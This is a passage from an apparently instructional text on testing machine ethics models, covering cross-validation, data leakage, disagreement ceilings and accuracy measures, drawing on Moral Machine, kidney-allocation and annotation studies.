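They could set aside 100 of the 500 answers, but the score would then depend on which 100 they happened to pick. Cross-validation avoids this by repeating the fitting and scoring until every answer has served as test data once. In k-fold cross-validation, k is the number of parts, or folds, into which the tester divides the data. With five folds, the steps are:

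1. Shuffle the 500 answers and deal them into five folds of 100.
2. Set the first fold aside and fit the model to the other 400 answers.
3. Use the fitted model to predict the 100 answers in the first fold, and record the share it gets right.
4. Start again with a fresh model and set the second fold aside, then the third, and so on.
5. Average the five scores.

If the scores are 78%, 74%, 81%, 76% and 76%, the average is 77%. That average means little without a baseline. If the nurses called the doctor in 70% of the refusals, a program that always predicted a call would score 70%, so the model improves on that by seven percentage points. Each round produced slightly different weights, so the average measures the fitting procedure rather than a single finished formula. Designers normally fit the model once more, to all 500 answers, before they install it.

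Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during fitting and inflates its score. It can happen even if nobody copies an answer. Suppose the designers try ten versions and report the cross-validation score of the best one. They have used the test answers to choose that version, so some of its score is probably due to luck. To get a fair score, they need to test it on other answers that they haven't used before making their choice.

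### The split decides what is tested

The shuffle in the first step looks innocent, but it settles what the score will mean. Suppose 100 people each judge the same 10 dilemmas, which gives 1,000 judgements. A tester can divide them in several ways:

| Held out | Used for fitting | Used for testing | Discarded | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 judgements at random | 800 | 200 | 0 | New answers from known people to known dilemmas |
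| 20 people | 800 | 200 | 0 | New people, known dilemmas |
| 2 dilemmas | 800 | 200 | 0 | Known people, new dilemmas |
| 20 people and 2 dilemmas | 640 | 40 | 320 | New people, new dilemmas |

The random split puts the same people and dilemmas in both the training and test sets. For a typical test judgement, the training set contains about seven other answers from the same person and about 80 other people's answers to the same dilemma.

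Suppose that 80% of people choose the same option in each dilemma, and that the popular option is "call the doctor" in five dilemmas and "accept the refusal" in the other five. A model that memorises the popular option for each dilemma will score about 80% on the random split. It will also score about 80% on new people, because its training data included all the dilemmas. On new dilemmas it can only guess, so it will score about 50%, a weakness that testing on new people would not reveal.

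The last row of the table is the strictest test and discards the most data. The tester fits the model to 80 people's answers to eight dilemmas and tests it on the other 20 people's answers to the other two. The tester has to discard the 20 people's 160 answers to the first eight dilemmas and the 80 people's 160 answers to the last two, because fitting to them would give the model information about the test people or the test dilemmas. That leaves only 40 test judgements. A score of 75% would have a margin of error of about 13 points even if all 40 were independent, and they are not, because they concern only two dilemmas. The tester can get more test data by rotating through five groups of people and five pairs of dilemmas. After all 25 combinations, the tester has used every judgement once as test data.

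Holding out two of ten dilemmas tests the model only on dilemmas of the same kind. If all ten concern refused medicine, the two held out will closely resemble the other eight. To find out how the model handles a patient's privacy, a tester has to fit it without any privacy dilemmas and then test it on some. Opinions and hospital rules also change, so a model that will be used next year should be fitted to earlier answers and tested on later ones. Shuffling the years together would let the model use later answers to predict earlier ones.

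Designers should split the data between training and testing to match how people will use the module. If the robot will assist the same nurses whose answers trained it, the designers should hold out some dilemmas for testing. If the manufacturer will sell it to other hospitals, the designers should also hold out some nurses, and preferably whole hospitals.

### Eight answers to predict five

The Moral Machine survey shows each respondent 13 crash dilemmas per session. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used survey data to test the model that Sivill later refitted to choices in virtual reality. They took the first session from each of 10,000 randomly selected respondents, a total of 130,000 decisions, and drew samples of 4 to 128 people. For each person in a sample, they fitted the model to the first eight answers and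 used it to predict the last five.

The model first converts the characters in a dilemma into more abstract features. For example, a female doctor counts as both female and a doctor. It then adds up the weighted features of those who would be saved under each choice. If U is the total for swerving minus the total for staying, the predicted probability that the person swerves is 1/(1 + e^(−U)), which is 50% at U = 0 and 73% at U = 1.

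Eight answers are far too few to determine a person's weights on 18 features. The model assumes that people's weights follow a bell curve around the group's average, so it can use other people's answers to fill the gaps in one person's. It also estimates which weights are correlated. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about an infant shifts the estimates for both.

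They compared this model with three simpler ones:

| Simpler model | What the full model's advantage, or the next model's, is meant to show |
|---|---|
| One set of weights for everybody, on the characters themselves | The second model's advantage over this one shows the value of abstract features |
| One set of weights for everybody, on the abstract features | The full model's advantage shows the value of individual weights |
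| Separate weights for each person, learned from that person's answers alone | The full model's advantage shows the value of learning from the group |

The full model became steadily more accurate as the samples grew. The model with separate weights could not improve in this way because it doesn't use other people's answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the gaps in accuracy between the models to individual ingredients. The first gap supports that interpretation fairly well. The other two support it less well because the full model also has links between weights, which all three simpler models lack, so some of the apparent gain from individual weights may come from those links.

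The test covers new answers from people already in the data. Most of the dilemmas were also new, since the survey generates them from millions of possible combinations, but they were all crashes, and each respondent judged them in a single sitting. For a new person, the model could predict only the group's average until that person had answered some dilemmas.

### An accuracy of 98% without a human answer

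Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, wanted a verdict from the whole public. Their system works in four steps:

1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes from many people, whom they call voters.
2. Fit a set of weights to each voter's choices.
3. Average all the voters' weights into one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, choose the option that scores highest under the summary.

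The data for the first step were 18,254,285 choices made by 1,303,778 Moral Machine respondents. In the second step, the probability that a voter prefers option X to option Y is Φ(s), where s is X's score minus Y's under that voter's weights and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ(s) rises from 0 to 1 as s increases, and equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the fourth step amounts to a vote. The summary model implies a distribution of rankings, which can be treated as an electorate's votes. Any voting rule will place the summary's top-scoring option first or joint first if the rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below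 it.

The proof applies to the electorate that the summary implies, which can differ from the real one because the summary averages voters' preferences. Suppose three voters' values of s are 1, 1 and −2.5. Their probabilities of preferring X are 84%, 84% and about 1%, which average 56%, so X should win a vote. But the three values of s average −0.17, so Y wins under the summary, because one voter's strong preference outweighs the milder preferences of the other two.

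Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much is lost by averaging the voters' models into one summary. On 3,000 test dilemmas, they compared the summary's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten, so averaging loses little. But the test compares only the outputs of fitted models, so it would give the same results even if every voter's model represented that voter poorly.

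Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting step only on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. With 30 choices from each of 20 simulated voters, the fitted weights picked the same winner out of five options as the true weights 84.3% of the time. With 100 choices each, they did so 92.4% of the time. For each real voter, the system had to estimate 23 weights from only about 14 choices. They acknowledge that this may be too few for accurate individual models, but expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average. Averaging does remove random noise, but not errors that the method makes in the same direction for most voters.

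They say they could not repeat this test on the real data because nobody knows which option 1.3 million people would collectively choose in a given dilemma. That is true, but they could still have held back a few of each voter's choices and predicted those, as Kim and colleagues did. They report that a related project, which helped a Pittsburgh charity allocate donated food, predicted choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Many of its few dozen participants had answered as many as 100 questions each.

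### Finding what a simple model has missed

A held-out score can show that a model is missing something, but not what it is missing. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used a flexible model to identify what was missing. Their data were about 15 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They split the data by dilemma. Many people had judged the same dilemma, so splitting by judgement would have put copies of it in both the fitting and test sets. In each of five splits, they used about 80% of the dilemmas for fitting and 20% for testing, with popular and rarely seen dilemmas in both sets.

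The interpretable model gave a value to each type of character and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It had 22 adjustable numbers, while the flexible model, a neural network, had more than 3,000. The network did worse on small samples but better with enough data, so the interpretable model must have left out some pattern in people's choices.

In large data sets, the biggest differences between a simple model's predictions and people's choices are often flukes, so they are an unreliable guide to what the model misses. In the worst case in one data set, a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The data showed 99.4% of 649 respondents choosing to kill the people, but in 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did so. The simple model's prediction of 11.5% was therefore probably closer to the truth than the recorded 99.4%.

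Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the neural network, which smooths over such flukes because it learns from all the dilemmas at once. The largest differences now had something in common. A person was crossing illegally in front of the car, and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. Most respondents swerved to save the person. The simple model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing added up to more than the difference in value between the person and the animal. So the researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals whatever the other circumstances. They added similar rules for age, sex, fitness, status and numbers, and went back to the network to look for more:

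| Model | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (the original simple model) | 75.6% |
| With general rules, such as humans before animals | 76.0% |
| With finer rules, such as doctors before other people | 76.4% |
| With rules that combine two conditions | 76.4% |
| With rules that combine three conditions | 76.8% |
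| Neural network | 76.8% |

The final model matched the network's accuracy, and people could still read every rule in it. The total gain in accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points, but that is about 37,000 more correct predictions across roughly three million test judgements.

This procedure also leaks information about the test data through the researchers. Each time they look at a score, revise the model and look again, they learn something about the data they will use to judge the final model. They stopped when the two models' scores were as close as they could get them, so the last score is not an entirely fresh test. Agrawal and colleagues recognised that such exploration can fit noise. They preregistered predictions for three of the patterns and tested them on 2,086 new people recruited online.

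In the first experiment, people had to choose between a human and a dog. In all 18 comparisons, they saved criminals less often than they saved other humans, by 11% to 28%. The third experiment used crossings without a signal, where it was unclear who had the right of way. As predicted, people gave the benefit of the doubt to women and athletes in the car's path but not to men or large people.

The second experiment gives the clearest example of a judgement that a simple model cannot represent by adding up people's values. Suppose a girl is on one side of the road and an old woman is on the other. Adding an adult woman to both sides changes nothing in the simple model, because her value cancels out. But when the girl's side was crossing illegally, people were harsher on a girl with an adult than on a girl alone, perhaps because they don't hold a child responsible for breaking the rule. The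 researchers predicted a difference in four comparisons and no difference in eight others. Three of the four showed a statistically significant difference, and seven of the eight showed none.

### Keeping a person out of the average

A model of individuals also has to predict better than the population average, and that average can itself leak information about the test data. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reanalysed ratings and comparisons of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes by about 20,000 people. The data did not include moral dilemmas, but the problem of predicting an unseen person is the same.

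Higashi divided the raters into ten folds and held out whole people from the fitting. The model then estimated each held-out person's weights from a few of their judgements, typically 20, and predicted the rest. Where the data allowed, he also held out some of the faces or pictures, so that both the person and the item were new. With ten folds of people and five of items, he paired each fold of people with one fold of items instead of running all 50 combinations.

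The rival prediction was the average rating given by other people. A tester can easily include the person whose rating is being predicted by mistake, and in an average of 20 people, that person's rating then makes up one twentieth of the result. Higashi found that this mistake would raise the apparent accuracy of the average by about 0.03, so he used only people in the training folds.

That matters because the effect he was looking for was also small. For ratings of facial attractiveness, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.590 with the population average and 0.622 with the individual model, a gain of about 0.03. Most leaks inflate the new model's score, but this one would have inflated the score of the population average and might have hidden the whole gain.

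Testing a model on held-out people from one sample also gives little evidence of how well it predicts people from other populations. In a study of artwork ratings, estimating individual weights from 100 ratings improved the correlation by 0.123 in the original sample of 553 raters. When 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated some of the same artworks, the improvement was only 0.028. Reducing the first sample to the size of the second did not explain the difference. Higashi could not tell whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale was responsible, but ten-fold cross-validation within the first sample would not have revealed the smaller improvement in the second.

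An average can also mislead. Most raters of the artworks leaned the same way between figurative and abstract art, but 28% leaned the other way, so a model that only strengthened or weakened the majority's preference would predict the opposite of what they preferred. Moral weights may reverse too. Kim and colleagues mention that some societies stress respect for the elderly and others stress protecting the young. A model that let people differ only in how strongly they favour the young could not represent the first group.

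### Right answers for other reasons

A model that passes the strictest of these tests still may not decide as people do. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. The participants said which facts about patients should count, then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained their reasoning. The patients differed in years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, working hours, time on the waiting list and criminal record.

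Much of what the 20 interviewees described does not fit a weighted sum with fixed weights. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before weighing them. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and some counted time on the waiting list only once it approached the point at which dialysis patients often die. Others made the weight of one fact depend on another, counting dependents only if they were young. Several ignored small differences. In hard cases, some decided on a single fact while others awarded points. Four changed their minds during the interview about what should count.

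A weighted sum can nevertheless reproduce such a person's choices, provided that the cases are of the right kind. Suppose someone gives a patient one point for having any dependents and 0.4 points for each year on the waiting list, while a fitted model gives 0.5 points for each dependent and the same 0.4 points per year. Now compare them on two pairs of patients:

| Pair of patients | The person's choice | The model's choice |
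|---|---|---|
| A has no dependents and has waited two years longer; B has two dependents | B, by 0.2 | B, by 0.2 |
| A has one dependent and has waited two years longer; B has four dependents | A, by 0.8 | B, by 0.7 |

If every pair in the data resembles the first one, the model will predict the person perfectly, and random held-out tests will not reveal its mistake, however many are run. The mistake appears only when the model is tested on a different kind of pair, and even then it may barely affect the score. Agrawal and colleagues had to add conditions dozens of words long to capture how people treat children who break the rules, but all their additions together raised the score by only 1.2 points.

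If a module only forecasts opinion, its reasoning doesn't seem to matter as long as its choices match people's. But a hospital committee has to defend its decision to the patient who did not get the kidney, and "you have fewer dependents" is a false account of the policy if the people who set it thought the number of dependents was irrelevant. One participant worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process".

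What people said in the interviews about their reasoning may differ from what they do, and Keswani and colleagues note that participants sometimes confused describing their own strategy with recommending a policy. When shown five strategies, many participants said that assigning weights was closest to theirs, although they couldn't give exact weights. The study did not fit models to the participants' choices, so it doesn't show that a weighted sum would have predicted those choices badly. It still gives good reason to doubt that a high score reveals how people think.

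Kim and colleagues had some indirect evidence on this. Among 1,727 American respondents, people took longer over dilemmas in which their model put the probability of swerving near 50%. The model had not used response times, so the match suggests that its probabilities reflected how hard the choices were. But a model built on thresholds might well predict that the same dilemmas are hard.

A richer formula could come closer to what the participants described. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit represent a moral case as reasons for and against each action. Each reason has a default weight, which other facts can raise, lower or cancel. For example, the fact that a patient has dependents could be a reason to give her the kidney, and the fact that they are all adults could cancel that reason. Their program estimates the weights from cases labelled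 with the right answers. It uses a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of weights, keeps those that best reproduce the known answers and varies them to produce the next batch.

This makes the learned weights easy to read, but they may not be the true ones. In the care robot's original case, every weight on benefit above 0.43 gives the same verdict, so knowing the right answer rules out only lower weights. Many cases narrow the range, but each extra way for one fact to modify another widens it again. The verdicts from two sets of weights can match on every known case but differ on the next, so a formula with more of these modifiers needs more data and a harder held-out test.

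### When the test is already on the internet

All these methods assume that the tester controls what the model has seen, which is usually not true of a language model. Its developer trained it on a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, where many dilemmas are published with their answers. The Moral Machine data are public, and so are the posts and verdicts on the Reddit forum. If a tester holds out a fifth of a public data set and adapts the model to the rest, the model may already have learned from that fifth during its original training.

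Cross-validation does not detect this problem if the whole data set was in the training text, because every fold is contaminated to about the same extent and the five scores will be similar. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of the test dilemmas and would get 70% of unfamiliar ones right. Its score will be 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%, and we cannot tell from that figure alone how much is due to memory and how much to judgement.

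Testers can partly address leakage in three ways. They can use dilemmas written after the developer collected the training text, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried to do by choosing recent posts. A drop in the score on later dilemmas suggests leakage, though the later ones may simply be harder. Testers can also write new dilemmas and keep them private, which works until somebody publishes them or a developer trains on the queries. Finally, they can change the facts that decide a well-known case. For example, they could change the MedEthEx case so that the patient fully understands the consequences of refusing the antibiotic and would benefit little from taking it. A model that still recommends persuading her may be reproducing the published answer.

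Published averages can leak information about the answers to a dilemma, even one that nobody has seen before. A language model trained on reports of the Moral Machine's results can use the finding that most respondents preferred to save the young to predict answers to a new crash dilemma. This is legitimate if the tester wants to forecast public opinion, but it is not evidence that the model can judge the case independently of those averages.

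## What accuracy is possible when people disagree and change their minds?

The care robot's model predicted 77% of the nurses' answers that were not used to fit it. That could be a poor score or nearly the best one possible, depending on how often the nurses agree with one another and how often they repeat their own answers when asked again.

### Two ceilings

Suppose 63% of people would give a kidney to patient A and 37% would give it to patient B. A module that returns one verdict for everybody can match at most 63% of their answers, by choosing A, and more data or a better algorithm won't raise that limit.

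The ceiling on accuracy over a set of cases is the average size of the majority. If the majorities in three cases are 63%, 53% and 72%, the ceiling is 63%. Adding three cases on which more than 99% of people agree raises it to 81%, so a developer can raise a module's best possible score by 18 points just by adding easy questions.

A module that is given the person's identity can do better, because it can predict A for some people and B for others. But people also change their answers. Response stability is how often a person gives their most frequent answer when asked the same question again. If a nurse chooses A 86% of the time, a model of her can be right at most 86% of the time on that question, by always predicting A.

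Her own earlier answer predicts her next one less accurately than the model does. If she answers A 86% of the time and B 14% of the time, two independent answers from her agree with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%. A model can score higher than this, for example 80%, because 76% is not the ceiling on accuracy. The 76% also applies only to someone who gives their usual answer exactly 86% of the time. In a group that averages 86%, some people always give the same answer and others answer almost at random. With a typical spread of 14 points, two answers from the same person agree about 80% of the time.

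Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, run the calculation backwards to estimate people's usual answers from a survey in which some questions appear twice. If r is the rate at which people contradict themselves and p is the chance that any one answer departs from the person's usual one, then r = 2p − 2p², which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. A contradiction rate of 24% means that p is 14%. Now let x be the share of people who usually choose A. If 63% of all answers are A, then 0.86x + 0.14(1 − x) = 0.63, so x is 68%. A single verdict can therefore match 68% of people's usual answers, but only 63% of the answers they actually give. This estimate makes the simplifying assumption that everybody wavers equally often.

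Gordon and colleagues applied the method to software that detects toxic comments. The usual score for this task is the chance that the software rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, and the best systems reached 0.95 when majority opinion defined "toxic". The researchers then tested an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's answer, and even it scored only 0.73 against individuals' usual answers. The correction made little difference on tasks where people mostly agree, such as recognising objects in pictures.

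A small panel makes the ceiling look too high if each person's own answers count towards the average they are compared with. Higashi avoided this mistake. If five people answer by tossing coins, their answers will match the majority 69% of the time on average, although nobody could predict more than half of them. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, a 2026 study of how people compare faces, calculates an upper bound with each participant's own answers in the average and a lower bound without them. Leaving each coin-tosser's own answers out of the comparison lowers the figure from 69% to 50%.

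### The same kidney choice, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how consistently people answer the same moral question. They asked online participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each participant completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session. Six pairs appeared in every session, once each in Study One and twice each in Study Two. The researchers varied the order of the patients and of their characteristics to make the repeats harder to recognise.

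They analysed only people who had answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 participants in Study One and 52 of the 82 recruits in Study Two. They also excluded any session in which someone failed an attention check by giving the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten.

Study Two described each patient by years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity. Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy and three to be controversial:

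| Repeated pair | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the first controversial pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20. A also had one more elderly dependent and a healthier weight, but B had waited two years longer and would be able to work 20 more hours a week. Individuals' stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 participants answered each of the six pairs the same way every time. In Study One, which used four characteristics, stability on the three pairs meant to be controversial was 90–95%, but only one of those pairs really divided people.

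Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the wavering. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer. On the most evenly divided pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for usual choices. Having too much to compare doesn't explain the wavering alone either, since people were 99% stable on the first easy pair, where the patients differed on all five characteristics, as they did in the controversial pairs.

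The best explanation was that people change their minds when the choice is close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each participant's choices and calculated the difference between the two patients' scores, which is the margin of that participant's implicit module. On the controversial pairs, choices were more stable when the margin was larger (rank correlation 0.54). Some of this correlation may be an artefact, because the fit included the repeated pairs, and when a participant switches between two patients, the fitted scores of those patients move closer together.

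### Why a person who never wavers is needed for comparison

The six repeated pairs are a small part of the data, so Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes across whole sessions. They fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session, used it to predict the choice in every possible pair of patients, and counted how often the predictions of two models of the same person matched. In Study Two, the predictions of random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, matched 79.6% of the time.

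Sixty answers leave much of a person's policy uncertain, and models fitted to different sets of 60 will make different predictions, so the 20% figure does not show that people change their minds about 20% of choices. The researchers therefore invented a participant with a rigid policy, who favours whoever has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of elderly dependents, and then goes through life gained, obesity and working hours in turn. They worked out how this participant would have answered the real participants' questions, and fitted a model to the answers from each session. These models agreed with one another only 88.6% of the time, although the policy never changed.

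That leaves a gap of 9 percentage points to attribute to real changes in how people decide, and even this may be too much. A policy that usually depends on a single characteristic could be easier to recover from 60 answers than one that weighs all five. If so, models of a perfectly consistent person who weighs all five might agree less than 88.6% of the time. A fairer control would simulate each participant's own fitted policy, applied consistently.

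Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that models of different people agreed almost as often, at 73.4%. But they fitted those models to all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers instead of 60. More data reduces the random error in a model, so the comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

### A moving target

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much of the same team, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers estimated each person's weights only from the pairs that were not repeated, which avoids the possible artefact in the earlier study. People still changed their answers more often when the scores were close.

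The figures may slightly overstate how stable the participants' answers were. A participant could see a repeated pair as few as six times, and someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would average a stability of about 66%, since one side usually comes up more often than the other.

Keswani and colleagues then tested how well models predicted each person's held-out answers. They compared participants whose answers and fitted models were both steadiest across sessions with those for whom both were least steady. The error rate for the least steady group was 16 percentage points higher when each person had their own neural network, and 5 points higher when a single language model learned from everybody's answers. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict answers that waver. But predictions for the least steady group also tended to get worse as more questions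 passed after the fitting, so some of these people's policies were probably drifting.

If a person's answers drift, the designers have to decide which ones the module should follow. The steadier participants tended to rely on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been tired and started taking shortcuts, which would make the earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices can't show which explanation is right, so somebody has to ask people for their reasons.

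Asking people the same question more than once can at least separate wavering from lasting disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that this can be done by taking how often answers from two different people disagree and subtracting how often two answers from the same person disagree. In the first controversial kidney pair, two people chosen at random would disagree 2 × 0.632 × 0.368 = 46.5% of the time. Based on the reported average and spread of stability, one person asked twice would disagree with themselves about 20.4% of the time. The difference of 26.1 points is due to people holding different views. More than two fifths of the apparent disagreement would therefore remain if the same person gave both answers. Most surveys ask each question only once, so their data don't allow this subtraction.

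### What the common measures reward

A ceiling tells the tester how high a score could go, but there are several ways to calculate the score. Suppose that in 80 of 100 refusals most nurses would call the doctor, and in the other 20 they would accept the refusal. The tester takes the nurses' majority as the reference standard and tries two versions of the care robot's module:

| | Nurses would call (80 cases) | Nurses would accept (20 cases) |
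|---|---|---|
| Version 1 calls | 76 | 12 |
| Version 1 accepts | 4 | 8 |
| Version 2 calls | 64 | 2 |
| Version 2 accepts | 16 | 18 |

Which version is better depends on the measure. The last column below is for a program that calls the doctor every time.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Always call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 85% | 50% |
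| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Weighted error, if a missed call is ten times as bad as a needless one | 52 | 162 | 20 |
| Weighted error, if a needless call is three times as bad as a missed one | 40 | 22 | 60 |

Raw accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the standard. It depends mostly on the common kind of case, so it doesn't show that Version 1 overrides 12 of the 20 patients whose refusals the nurses would respect.

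Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of case, which were 95% and 40% for Version 1. It makes the overridden patients visible in the score, but only by counting each mistake about them four times as heavily as a missed call, because there are a quarter as many cases of that kind. Nobody chose that ratio on moral grounds, and if the next hospital had 50 cases of each kind, the same measure would count the two mistakes equally.

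Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Version 1 calls the doctor in 88 of the 100 cases and the nurses in 80, so if their decisions were unrelated they would agree 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 72.8% of the time. They agree 84% of the time, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.728)/(1 − 0.728) = 0.41. A program that always calls has a kappa of zero. But when one answer dominates, kappa can be very low despite high agreement. If the nurses and the module each accept only two refusals in 100, and not the same two, they agree on 96 cases and kappa is slightly below zero.

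With weighted error, the tester assigns a weight to each kind of mistake according to how bad it is, then adds up the weighted mistakes, so a lower score is better. The tester's value judgments are more explicit here than in any of the other measures, and easier to dispute. If a missed call is more than twice as bad as a needless one, the program that never respects a refusal scores better than both versions. A tester who finds that absurd has probably put too little weight on overriding patients. The weights on errors need the same sensitivity analysis as the weights in the module. They should also depend on the case, since failing to call about heart medicine is much worse than failing to call about a vitamin tablet.

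### Are language models better than the annotators?

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) reports that language models usually rank among the top 25% of human annotators at recognising moral content, though the choice of measure matters for this result. The models classified posts and news extracts by whether each one expressed a concern with care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity, but did not give moral verdicts. In the data, nearly 700 people made more than 250,000 annotations of over 100,000 texts.

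The annotators often disagreed, so Skorski and Landowska estimated the true labels with a Bayesian model instead of taking a majority vote. The model estimates how often each annotator detects a concern that is present and how often they report one that is absent. It estimates the true label of each text at the same time, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable.

Suppose a text is equally likely to express care or not. One annotator marks care in 90% of the texts that express it and 10% of those that don't. Two others each mark it in 40% of the texts that express it and 10% of those that don't. The first says yes and the other two say no. The yes multiplies the odds that care is present by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each no multiplies them by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The odds are then 4 to 1, so there is an 80% chance that the text expresses care, although the majority said it doesn't.

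Measured against labels estimated in this way, the human annotators missed 52.7% of the moral concerns and the language models missed 19.4%. The models had a higher false alarm rate, 16.1% compared with 10.1% for the humans. On these averages, balanced accuracy is about 82% for the models and 69% for the humans. Raw accuracy could favor the humans instead. If only 10% of texts expressed a given concern, the humans would be right about 86% of the time and the models about 84%. The humans have higher raw accuracy whenever the concern appears in fewer than about 15% of texts.

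The marking is also partly circular. Skorski and Landowska added each language model to the data as one more annotator, so its labels helped to decide the true labels they marked it against. The news extracts had an average of only 1.3 human annotations each, so the model's labels were a large share of the evidence there. This doesn't guarantee a high rank, since GPT-5 mini came near the middle of the annotators on three of the five concerns in those extracts. But the result would be more convincing if the true labels came from people alone.

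The Bayesian model also assumes that every text has one true label. It can represent uncertainty about that label, but if annotators persistently disagree about what counts as a concern with care, it has to treat some of them as mistaken. In one example, a commenter asked whether the French president should get rid of Algeria's dictator. Claude Sonnet 4 found concerns with care, fairness and authority, but no human annotator had found any moral language. The researchers count this as a human oversight, though Claude could equally have read too much into a short comment.

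When a question has a single true answer, testers can calculate an upper limit on people's accuracy without knowing that answer. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that annotators' average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average rate of agreement. Suppose each annotator is right with probability a, and one being right makes the others no less likely to be right. Two annotators are then both right at least a² of the time, and they agree whenever both are right, so they agree at least a² of the time. If they agree 67% of the time, a is at most √0.67, or 82%. For a controversial kidney choice, this limit may be meaningless, because two people can disagree without either being wrong.

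### Matching the whole distribution

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model's answers divide in the same proportions as people's, rather than whether they match one right answer. If 63% of people find an act acceptable and the model's answer is "acceptable" in 90% of runs, the gap is 27 percentage points. A model that gives the majority's answer every time would have the best possible accuracy here, but a gap of 37 points.

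The study used 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?*, with an average of 32 human judgements each. Another model had retold the dilemmas without the forum's slang, to make it harder for the models being tested to recall the original posts. Ten language models, all since superseded, then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

The average gap was about 25 points for OpenAI's models and larger for the rest. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender didn't help. Mixing the answers of several models reduced the gap to 22 points. All of them did well when people nearly agreed and badly when people were divided. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap was about 30 points even for the mixture, because the models often gave the same answer in nearly every run, usually "acceptable".

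In average error, the best single models did about as well as a program that called every act acceptable in exactly half its runs, whatever the dilemma. The dilemmas fell into five groups of almost equal size, from those with a majority of 50–60% to those with a majority of 90–100%. Such a program would miss by about 5 points in the most divided group and 45 in the least divided, or about 25 overall.

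The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most frequent values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. For each run, Russo and colleagues therefore drew a few values at random, in proportion to how often people cited them on that topic, and told the model to judge the dilemma with those in mind. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas.

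The overall improvement is impressive, even though the values came partly from people's comments on the test dilemmas, which is a mild form of leakage. The 5 points are harder to interpret, because the program that always splits its answers evenly would do as well on those dilemmas. A model with exactly the right probabilities would do slightly worse, because in 32 independent runs its share of "acceptable" answers would be about 7 points off by chance.

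### Should a module that must act copy a divided public?

A module that describes public opinion needs to reproduce the proportions, but one that allocates kidneys has to choose a recipient. If it copied the public on the 63–37 case, it would give the kidney to A 63% of the time and to B the rest of the time. Its verdicts would match a randomly chosen answer 0.63² + 0.37² = 53% of the time, 10 percentage points less often than if it always chose A. Gordon and colleagues make a similar point about websites, where a comment either stays up or comes down. A model that perfectly predicts the division of opinion can still lead to decisions that many users reject.

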